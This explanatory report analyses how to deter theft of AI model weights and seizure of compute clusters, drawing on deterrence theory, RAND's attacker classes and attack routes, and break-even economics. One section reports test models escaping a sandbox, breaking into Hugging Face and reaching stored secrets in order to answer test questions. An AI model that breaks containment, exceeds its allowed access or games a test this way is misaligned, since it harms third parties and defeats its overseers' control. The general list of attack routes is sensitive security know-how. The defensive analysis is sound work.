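# Deterring the theft of AI model weights and the seizure of compute clusters

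## What is being protected and what deterrence means

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A compute cluster is a large set of AI chips, networked in one or more data centres, on which developers train and run models. Both are expensive to produce and attract thieves, from criminals to foreign intelligence services. Efforts to protect them draw on computer security, which mostly aims to keep intruders out, and on deterrence theory, Cold War thinking about how to persuade an adversary not to attack.

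### Weights and clusters

During training, software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the model's outputs are good enough. The developer then saves the weights as a file. To run the model, a computer loads the file onto AI chips and processes each request through a long series of multiplications with the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND, describes the weights as the parameters that encode an AI's "core intelligence". The program that runs the model matters much less, since competent engineers can write another. Anyone with the weights and suitable chips therefore has the model, which is why RAND also calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

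*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the investment behind the weights of a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) at hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, data and labour. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts it at billions of dollars in research and development, presumably because it counts more of the spending. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model through a service with safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a thief could run the same model, potentially with no safeguards at all, and would have no reputation or legal position to protect.

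The size of model weights helps the defender. The files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, as an employee might with an idea for a better algorithm. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because moving that much data out of a building unnoticed is hard.

A cluster is valuable for more than the model weights stored on it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists what an advanced data centre holds as specialised chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights. A captor could use the chips to train or run its own models, but only for as long as it could keep the machines running. Large sites often draw gigawatts of electricity, and the loss of cooling, transformers or generators can take a whole cluster offline. Replacement parts may also be hard to get. TIME's *Every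 AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* relays a forecast that China, which makes many of the generators and transformers in American data centres, would let delivery times lengthen if the race for advanced AI became tight. A captor that relied on others for parts would be vulnerable to similar delays. It would also need the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and people who know how to run it.

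Brookings notes that a smuggler can move standalone processors such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a far larger chip, is much harder to steal. Capture can therefore mean either removing a few crates of chips or using soldiers to seize the site where they are installed.

Theft and seizure also affect the owner differently. Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer can keep selling the model and may not notice the theft. But the developer has permanently lost exclusive control, because anyone with a copy can make more and keep them where the developer will never find them. An owner whose chips are seized loses them immediately and knows it, but also knows what is missing and roughly where it is. The owner can still respond by cutting off supplies, disabling the hardware remotely if its design allows, or bargaining for its return.

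### Four separate events

People use the phrase "stealing AI" loosely to mean any of four things. "Seizure" here means taking either of the first two, whether by force, by law or by stealth.

| Event | What the attacker gains | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Covert copying of weights (exfiltration) | The whole model, ready to run on suitable chips | Exclusive control; the original stays in place |
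| Capture of hardware | Chips, plus any weights on them that the captor can read | The use of the chips, and possibly exclusive control of the weights |
| Destruction | Nothing to use, but a rival falls behind | Chips, buildings and time; the weights survive if a copy exists elsewhere |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the original's abilities | Part of a commercial lead; the weights never leave |

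In a single break-in at a data centre, an attacker could copy model weights, sabotage machines and carry hardware away. Lawfare observes that data centres increasingly hold model weights, and that where several companies lease space in the same building, an intruder may not need a complex hack because he can walk in and plant a device or alter a machine.

Security analysts have long distinguished computer network exploitation, which takes confidential information against the owner's wishes, from computer network attack, which disrupts or destroys. Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, sets out these terms in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016/17). Exploitation is far more common. A defender who finds hostile code in a network cannot always tell which one its author intended, and so may have to choose a response without knowing whether the intrusion is theft or sabotage.

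Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, which is already a clear case of destruction. According to Brookings, the attacks caused structural damage and cut power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that Iran targeted two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that debris from a downed drone hit the third, in Bahrain. Iran gained no chips or weights from the attacks, and disk encryption would not have changed the outcome.

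*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) defines distillation as the use of API access, the connection through which customers' programs query a model, to extract the model's capabilities systematically. The distiller collects the model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Securing the weights does not prevent this, but developers can counter it through how they run the service, for instance by watching for suspicious accounts. Distillation still matters to deterring theft, because a rival who can get much of what it wants this way has less reason to risk stealing the weights.

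No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But covert copying is the event on the list least likely to be discovered.

### Denial and punishment

To deter someone, in Nye's definition, is to make them believe that they will lose more by an action than they can expect to gain. Glenn Snyder, an American theorist of national security, distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial in a 1959 monograph, and Snyder (1961), *Deterrence and Defense*, developed the distinction into a fuller theory. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) restates it in modern terms. Deterrence by punishment threatens losses far greater than anything the aggressor could win, while deterrence by denial aims to make the attack fail. In terms of expected value, a denial threat reduces the benefits of defiance and a punishment threat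 increases the losses from it (Schaub, 2009). For model weights, denial would include a data centre that is very hard to rob and hardware that stops working for unauthorised users. Punishment would include sanctions or criminal charges.

Snyder was thinking of Europe, where denial meant armies able to hold ground and punishment meant nuclear weapons. Aihito Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* compares the two, drawing on the 1959 monograph. A defender is very likely to carry out a threat of denial, and the damage to the attacker is fairly low and easy for the attacker to estimate. Punishment does high damage that is hard to estimate, and the defender is less likely to carry it out because the other side may hit back just as hard.

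Part of this applies to data centres. A lock keeps working without a new political decision, whereas a government has to decide after each theft whether responding is worth a quarrel with a major power. The point that denial is easy to estimate applies poorly. Yamashita bases it on the plentiful official information about denial forces, but companies do not publish the details of their defences. Attackers have to guess at them or probe, so denial here loses one of the advantages it has in Snyder's scheme.

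Snyder conceded, in a remark that Yamashita quotes, that no "absolutely sharp distinction" separates the two functions. Much of what a defender can do falls in between and can be called "cost imposition", which means raising what an attacker must spend, risk or forfeit before, during or after an attempt. A defence that an intruder will eventually beat can still take months of skilled work to overcome, and Nye argues that attackers take this into account because their time and money are limited. He also gives an example of a forfeit, in which the victim of an anonymous attack publishes the attacker's code and everyone else patches the flaw it relied on. If that flaw was previously unknown, the attacker loses an expensive tool without the victim having to identify them.

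### How denial differs from defence

Deterrence by denial is distinct from defence. Snyder distinguished defence, which reduces an enemy's capability to do harm, from deterrence, which works on the enemy's intentions. The same security measure can do both, or succeed at one and fail at the other.

Suppose a safe takes thirty minutes to drill open, and a guard arrives ten minutes after the alarm (the numbers are only illustrative). Any competent burglar could open the safe if left alone with it for an afternoon, but a burglar who knows both figures doesn't try, and the guard never has to respond. If another burglar wrongly believes the drilling takes five minutes, he breaks in and the guard catches him. The defence has held, but deterrence has failed, and the owner has a damaged safe. If the drilling really does take five minutes but every burglar believes it takes thirty, nobody tries, and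 the owner is secure until somebody finds out.

So denial depends on how the attacker estimates its chances. It can prevent an attack without a fight, but an attacker who overestimates its chances may attack anyway, and deterrence has then failed even if the attack is defeated. Nye gives Pearl Harbor as an example of a bad estimate. Japan might have judged the consequences of attacking more accurately if it had better understood how resilient the United States would be. He adds that a state seldom makes such judgments as a single actor. Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have quite different views of what risk is acceptable, and a defender cannot be sure whose view will prevail.

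Publishing details of a site's defences would help an intruder plan, but defences can't deter attackers who don't know about them. The best available compromise is probably for a developer to show that its defences are strong without revealing how they work, though attackers would then have to take some of that strength on trust.

### Threats, and why they come too late

Thomas Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), starts from a similar contrast, between fending off an assault and making someone afraid to attempt it. Brute force succeeds when it is used, but the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because its purpose is to influence a choice the other side has not yet made. The target must therefore expect the pain but also believe that good behaviour will avoid it. If a government expects sanctions on its chip imports whether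 or not it steals a model, the sanctions give it little reason to leave the model alone.

The target must also believe the threat. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that some threats are inherently persuasive, some have to be made persuasive, and some are bound to look like bluffs. Nobody doubts that a country will fight for its own territory, but it has to work to convince others that it will fight for someone else's. Much of that work consists of giving up its own ways to back out, as a general does when he burns the bridge behind his troops to show the enemy that they will not retreat.

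A threat to punish the theft of a company's model weights is more like a promise to defend an ally than a threat to defend the homeland. Gekker and colleagues note that frontier systems are mostly held by private companies, and that the United States has not said how it would respond if someone stole or sabotaged them. They propose a detailed internal policy, largely classified, and a deliberately less specific public statement. Officials like such vagueness because it keeps their options open. But Schelling warned that deterrence usually fails because an adversary thinks he has found an option that the government neglected to close off.

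Even if a threat of retaliation is wholly credible, carrying it out does not undo the attack or theft that it punishes. Schelling says of the American threat to devastate the Soviet Union that a hundred million deaths would be "useless in stopping the Soviet attack", especially if they came afterwards. Similarly, the threat of punishment can influence a state's decision to steal model weights, and carrying it out may influence the next thief, but it does not reverse the theft. Stolen weights are also harder to recover than stolen chips. A state under pressure might return captured chips, which the owner could count, but if it promised to delete copied weights, the owner would have no way to check that no copy remained.

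### Nye's wider list

Classical deterrence theory had two main mechanisms, denial and punishment, to which Nye adds entanglement and norms. Purists may object that these additions are not deterrence, but Nye considers the dispute mainly semantic. He can cite Snyder, who accepted that an aggressor might hold back for fear of losing moral standing with uncommitted countries.

Entanglement means that a successful attack also hurts the attacker, through ties that both sides value. Nye recounts that in 2009 China's military urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings in retaliation for American arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out what this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. A state that depends on the victim's markets has a similar reason to hesitate before a theft that is likely to damage relations. North Korea has few such ties, so entanglement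 gives it little reason to hesitate.

Norms work through reputation, and they seem unlikely to do much to protect weights because it is hard to shame a government for something its accusers also do. Nye describes most serious intrusions as espionage of some kind, and international law as ambiguous about the status of cyber threats, including espionage.

The four means of deterrence differ in how much they depend on attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. Punishment depends on it heavily, and shaming those who break norms depends on it to some degree. Denial does not, because defenses work the same way whoever the attacker is. Neither does entanglement, because the attack harms the attacker's own interests whether or not anyone identifies them. Denial's independence from attribution is a further reason to put it first when protecting weights, which no one can recall once they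 are stolen.

How much defence can achieve depends on the attacker. Nye thinks good defences can eliminate most attacks by unsophisticated intruders. In a later column for The Strategist, *Deterrence in cyberspace*, he grants that a major military or intelligence agency, with time and effort, is likely to penetrate most defences. Against such an agency, he relies on defence and the threat of punishment together to change its judgement of whether an attack is worthwhile, rather than to keep it out permanently.

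## Who might steal or seize, and by what routes

Security engineers usually start from a threat model, a description of who might attack, what resources they have and which routes they could take. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides one for companies that develop frontier models. It sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 ways to get at the weights, and uses expert judgement to estimate each class's chance of success with each. These estimates fit a foreign spy service or a criminal gang better than an employee, a company's own government, an army or an AI system.

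### Five classes of attacker

RAND ranks attackers in classes by operational capacity (OC), which combines the people, time, money and existing access behind an attack. Each class has a matching security level (SL), the protection that should stop attackers in that class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations | Matching protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; skilled hackers attacking at random | SL1 likely thwarts these |
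| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professionals; strong groups on low-priority targets | SL2 likely thwarts most of these |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 likely thwarts these |
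| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 likely thwarts most of these |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states want most | A developer could plausibly claim that SL5 thwarts most of these |

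The classes describe operations rather than organisations. An expert's attack on thousands of random targets counts as OC1, and a good criminal group's attack counts as OC2 when the group isn't trying very hard. The leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The class of attack a developer faces therefore depends partly on how badly a government wants its model. If the developer can persuade that government not to make the model a top priority, the government may still attack, but with a hundredth of the budget.

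A billion-dollar OC5 operation would be a large expense even for a state. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, so a single OC5 operation would take up a large part of its effort for years. The United States allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020.

Budgets can also be misleading because states reuse their tools. An analyst might estimate that a tool for remotely taking over someone's Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but RAND points out that a state that already has one pays far less to use it again. Forcing the state to reuse the tool therefore adds little to its costs, unless the defender also exposes the flaw the tool exploits.

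Insiders are hard to place on the scale because they have much less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but much better access. RAND puts the two in one class because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the defenses only partly overlap.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. It included a route if there was evidence that somebody had used it in a real attack, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. It also included a few routes that several experts said states had used, although there was no public evidence of this.

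| Category | Routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not patched, or one that its maker doesn't know about (a "zero-day") |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking its encryption; building a secret backdoor into a product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
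| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software; distillation |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a device; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a supplier, or code that the developer builds on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |

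Some of these attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. Strong defenses against one category of attack don't protect against the others, so a developer with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

### How to read the scores

RAND scores each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, 2 for 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, for more than 80 per cent. These rows show the range:

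| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These scores give an amateur roughly an even chance of tricking somebody at a typical technology company, and a criminal syndicate a better than four in five chance. The scores are for a victim with only SL1 defences, so a well-protected developer should do better than they suggest. However, if a route consists of beating one particular defence, such as tamper-proof hardware, its scores are for a victim that has that defence.

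These scores estimate the chance that a single operation against a single target brings the attacker closer to the weights. A complete theft usually takes several such steps, so it is less likely to succeed. If a theft took three steps with a 70 per cent chance each (an illustrative figure), it would succeed about a third of the time. Repeated attempts raise the odds. Ten attempts with a 10 per cent chance each would produce at least one success about 65 per cent of the time if they were independent, but they often aren't, since one patch can stop all ten.

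Military takeover gets the lowest score for every class except OC5, and even there the estimated chance is only 20 to 40 per cent. RAND asked its experts to consider whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, as well as whether it could succeed. A major army could surely occupy a data centre if it could reach one, so the low score presumably reflects how rarely a government would start a fight over one. The estimate therefore already includes some deterrence, and it would be a mistake to use it for a data centre in a country where fighting has started.

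### Where the scores come from

The scores are based on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The rest were government security specialists, people from the security industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. They gave first estimates, commented on drafts and then debated the scores in workshops, though most commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND discarded claims that contradicted known cases, and it describes the result as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average.

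The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and more about ordinary hacking than about attacks through spies, suppliers or physical access. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers a frontier developer has most reason to fear.

These estimates may also be too low. Attackers presumably have methods that no defender has seen, and RAND notes that most intrusions by the most persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

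The scores date from 2024, when AI was much less useful to hackers. RAND marked seven routes as likely to change very quickly, including social engineering and everything in the AI-specific category. It did not mark finding zero-days, for which it gave amateurs the lowest score. AI systems became far better at breaking into computers in the year before July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. An amateur who can use such a system probably belongs higher in the table than a budget of $1,000 implies.

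### Ideas leak more easily than weights

Thieves may also want a developer's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND scheme to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It keeps the five classes of attacker and the nine categories but lists 44 routes. Most come from the 2024 list, with some merged, split or dropped. Six are specific to insights: surveillance from outside the premises, surveillance from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets.

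Experts at the study's workshop thought that even an insight as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Weights, by contrast, are far too large to pass on in conversation. The 20 experts the study drew on were consistently most concerned about human intelligence. They also judged several routes feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

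A thief who has a model's weights can run it immediately but may not learn how to build the next one, although the weights reveal some of the methods used to make it. A stolen training method can improve every later model if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The gains can be large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

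For a state with its own AI industry, stealing the method for training a model can partly substitute for stealing the weights. If a developer protects its weights well but its researchers' conversations badly, such a state may recruit a researcher instead. A criminal group with few chips can't use the method itself, but it could steal the method to sell to someone who can.

### Insiders

The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that people inside an organisation are a significant danger. Bribery and extortion both score 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for everyone below OC4 but 5 for OC5, so a top-priority state operation would probably succeed in placing one at an ordinary company. Protection against insiders begins at SL3, which limits how many people can reach the weights and makes them work through software that hinders copying.

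Threats of punishment should work better on an employee than on a foreign government. The employee has a career to lose and usually lives within reach of the courts, and access logs may record who opened which file. The threat is weaker if the employee plans to move to a country that will not extradite them. It may fail completely if the employee is being extorted and has to weigh prosecution against what the extortioner has threatened. A safe way to report the extortion might do more to prevent the theft than a longer prison sentence would. Penalties for theft cannot deter people who don't realise they are giving anything away, which is a large part of the problem with protecting insights.

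Making theft harder also helps deter it. If copying the weights requires approval from several colleagues, a spy has to recruit or deceive all of them, and each attempt is another chance for someone to report the spy.

### Host governments and armed forces

The threat model mostly assumes a foreign state that wants to copy weights without being noticed. A government with authority over the site can act openly, by ordering a company to hand over data or sending officers with a warrant. RAND warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically.

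Seizure is the extreme case of a power that governments already use in milder forms. Hindustan Times reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports instead that Washington considered limiting foreign access but did not do so after Anthropic added safeguards. In both accounts, the government influenced how a private company offered its models without entering a data centre. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes a bill, the Frontier Act, that would let the American government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The power to suspend a model is much weaker than the power to take it, but both come from law, and encryption does not protect a company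 from a lawful order to decrypt.

A developer can do little to threaten its own government. It can go to court, which makes a seizure harder where judges are independent, and it can warn that investors will notice. Its best protection is probably to decide in advance which countries will hold its weights. If the site is abroad, the developer's home government can also threaten the host government, for instance with the loss of future chip supplies. A host that wants foreign companies to keep building data centres there also has its own reason not to seize them.

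An armed force that occupies a site has more time than a burglar or a bribed technician, who has to finish before anyone notices. Soldiers who hold a building can bring in specialists and work on the machines for weeks. Guards and fences meant to stop criminals will not keep them out, so the remaining options are to make the hardware useless to them or to deter the attack as governments deter any other invasion.

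Attribution is seldom a problem when troops seize a compute cluster. The victim's government can threaten a known opponent, and it can do so before the attack. The credibility of these threats depends on how much the site matters to that government and its allies. A company has no army, so it has to rely on a state that may have other priorities when the attack comes.

### AI systems acting without instructions

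None of the five classes describes an AI system that breaks into computers without being told to. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, with some of their safeguards turned down. According to Business Standard, the models were in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They exploited a flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for secret information that would help them in the test.

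OpenAI's models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, got into OpenAI's own systems, and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Such secrets are typically passwords and keys, which an intruder can use to reach better-protected systems or data. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models also got out of internal tests and hacked companies.

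The models were trying to get test answers rather than weights. But an AI system that runs on a developer's cluster resembles an insider, because it starts inside many of the defences. A scale that measures attackers in people and dollars also fits such a system poorly, since a developer can run many copies of a model at once and each can keep trying.

Threats of punishment seem unlikely to influence such a system, which has no money or liberty to lose. Its developer can retrain it or switch it off, but it is unclear whether that prospect would restrain it. Obstacles may be more effective. Ariel Herbert-Voss, who runs the security firm RunSybil, told the Hindustan Times that the system appeared to have chosen the hack as the quickest way to answer a test question. If so, making the hack harder might have led the system to return to the intended method, or just to attack another victim. Penalties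 can still influence the developer, which decides how to isolate its tests and how closely to monitor them.

Attribution was also difficult. Hugging Face found the intrusion but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI came forward. If the victim had been a government agency and the developer had kept quiet, officials might well have suspected a foreign state.

### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, but it notes other breaches at leading AI companies, such as an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

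RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Anyone who already has a copy of a model can leak it without breaking in.

In 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, asked five AI companies for details of every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach their weights illegally. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, writes that few cases of stolen weights are known, perhaps counting leaks such as Meta's. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relays an early December 2026 Financial Times report on security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. The Financial Times report contained no evidence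 that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*.

### What the lack of known thefts means

How reassuring this record is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose that, before looking at the record, an analyst puts the chance that someone has stolen a frontier model at *p*, and the chance that such a theft would have come out by now at *d*. If nothing has come out, the chance that a theft has happened anyway is

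*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

As an illustration, suppose *p* is 30 per cent. If nine in ten thefts would become public, the absence of public reports lowers the figure to about 4 per cent. If only one in ten would, the figure falls only to about 28 per cent, so the analyst learns almost nothing from that absence.

The right value of *d* depends on the attacker. An amateur would probably boast or post the files, and a criminal gang would have to approach buyers or demand a ransom. The lack of any such episode is fairly good evidence that no amateur or gang has a leading closed model. An intelligence service would tell no one and run its copy on its own machines, so the public record is very weak evidence about whether one has stolen a model, especially as most top-level state operations never become public.

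Victims may not notice an intrusion. Warning signs appeared two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signs of unauthorised behaviour should have triggered a faster response, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). The models involved were OpenAI's own, running in its tests. A foreign intelligence service that had spent years planning how to stay hidden would be harder to spot.

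Rivals' products provide little evidence of whether weights have been stolen. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model not far behind the American frontier, American officials accused it of distillation. Transformer observes that nobody knows how much of the model's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. It would be just as hard to tell how much a model owed to stolen weights. Chinese companies still distill American models, which suggests that they lack the weights, but their government may have weights that it hasn't shared with them.

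## What an attacker stands to gain and lose

An attacker who could reach a developer's weights still has to decide whether to try. A simple way to model that decision is as a bet, with a stake, a prize and some chance of winning. The attack is worth making if

*pV* > *C* + *qP*

An attack breaks even on average when its chance of success, *p*, equals (*C* + *qP*)/*V*. Here *C* is the cost of the operation, *q* is the chance that somebody punishes the attacker, *P* is what the punishment (sanctions, for example) would cost the attacker, and *V* is what the prize is worth to the attacker. If *p* is lower than this, the attacker can expect to lose more than it gains.

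### The break-even chance

Suppose a stolen model would be worth $2 billion to a foreign state (the sums here are illustrative). The table shows the chance of success the state would need for an attack to pay.

| Cost of the operation | Chance and size of penalty | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | None | 2.5% |
| $50 million | 30% chance of losing $500 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | None | 50% |
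| $1 billion | 30% chance of losing $500 million | 57.5% |

RAND estimates that an ordinary state operation (OC4) costs at most $10 million, and that an OC5 operation, the kind leading states reserve for their top priorities, costs at most $1 billion. A state that expected no penalty would break even on a $10 million operation with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, so even a small chance would justify an attempt. A defence that only an OC5 operation could beat would raise the break-even chance to 50 per cent.

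The rule assumes that the penalty is equally likely whether the attack succeeds or fails. If the victim retaliates only after a successful theft, the condition becomes *p*(*V* − *qP*) > *C*. In the $50 million case, the break-even chance then falls from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent, so the threat loses nearly all its effect. An attacker with a one-in-twenty chance of success cares mostly about the consequences of failure. Governments that want to deter attacks that are unlikely to succeed therefore have to detect and punish failed attempts as well as successful thefts.

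### What the weights are worth to a thief

One gain from stealing a model's weights is avoiding the cost of training a similar model. Estimates of the investment behind a frontier model range from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, but a thief saves that money only if it would otherwise have spent it. A national AI programme that was about to train a similar model would save most of it. A criminal gang would never have trained one, so it gains only what a buyer would pay for the weights or what it can earn by using them.

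The amount a thief saves by stealing weights also shrinks with time, because the thief avoids the current cost of training such a model, not what the developer paid. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year as algorithms and chips improve. At that rate, stealing weights that cost $1 billion to train would save a thief $500 million after six months and $250 million after a year.

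A state racing to develop AI may value time more than money. A laboratory a year behind the frontier would catch up as soon as it got the stolen weights working, and could use the model to speed up its own research. The advantage lasts until the laboratory would have reached the same level anyway, or until the frontier has moved so far ahead that the stolen model no longer matters.

A thief can also use the model without safeguards and without the developer watching. Safeguards can obstruct even legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models. According to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, it first sent its logs to leading commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. An intelligence agency with stolen weights would not face these blocks, and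 no company would have a record of its questions. Some agencies could value that privacy more than the savings.

### What a thief still has to pay

A thief needs chips to run stolen weights. Ord considers a future in which the computing used for training levels off at roughly that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while developers use a hundred times more for inference, the computing a model does each time it answers. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the shrinking cost of training a GPT-4-class model. Running the model on the scale of today's leading services would cost far more than that, so Ord concludes that securing weights would matter less.

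The argument depends on how developers use the extra computing. Ord also describes a path on which they use heavy inference during training, for instance by having a model think at length about problems and then training a new model to reach the same answers quickly. Ord considers the effects of this path more ambiguous, but it makes the weights more attractive to a thief because the developer has already paid for much of the computing.

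Recent tests suggest that weights still matter a great deal. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and asked models to take it over. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which used less inference. Its improvement must therefore come mainly from the model itself.

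These figures also limit how far Ord's point applies. A commercial rival that wants to serve millions of users with stolen weights would need an enormous number of chips. A spy agency that wants to break into fifty networks would pay about $8,000 at AISI's cost per run, and perhaps several times that on worse hardware. Inference costs therefore reduce the value of stolen weights much more for the rival than for the spy agency.

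A shortage of good chips also makes a stolen model less valuable, because a state that can run only a few copies gets less from it each month. China's home-grown chips still lag in quality, according to a British government assessment described in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Restrictions on chip sales therefore protect weights too.

### Cheaper substitutes

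*V* should measure how much better off the thief is with the stolen model than with the best alternative it could get legally or cheaply. Alternatives include distillation and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Suppose an open model would give the state in the table 70 per cent of the $2 billion. Stealing the closed model then adds only $600 million, and the break-even chance in the second row rises from 10 to 33 per cent.

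Both defenders and attackers already use open-weight models. When commercial models refused to help with an analysis, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. ITPro reports that Russian cyber actors have been retraining open models for intelligence work instead of developing their own. So a hacker with modest needs seems to have little reason to steal a frontier model.

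Substitutes are less useful to a state that wants capabilities only the best model has. AISI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shows that a model can succeed completely where the previous generation failed completely. Such a state may want only the 30 per cent that substitutes lack. An open release protects stronger closed models a little, but it does so by giving attackers much of what they might have stolen.

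### The economics of defence

The break-even rule shows when an attack is worthwhile, but not how much a defender should spend to prevent it. *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, a 2002 paper by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland, gave an early answer. It considers a firm that can spend money to reduce the chance of a breach, with each extra dollar buying less protection than the last. For the two families of curves it uses to relate spending to the chance of a breach, the firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, about 37 per cent, of the loss it would expect without the spending. This ceiling depends on diminishing returns, so the best level of spending can exceed it if the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more, as with a wall that is useless until it is finished.

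In their model, the firm's defences change how much damage the attacker does but not whether it attacks. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, replaced this attacker with one that reacts. They adapted a weapons-deployment model first posed at RAND around 1951. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other sees the commitment before choosing.

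In this game the defender first spends money to lower *s*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker then chooses how many attempts to make. Each costs *c*, and a breach is worth *G*. The attacker gives up entirely if

*s* ≤ 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*)

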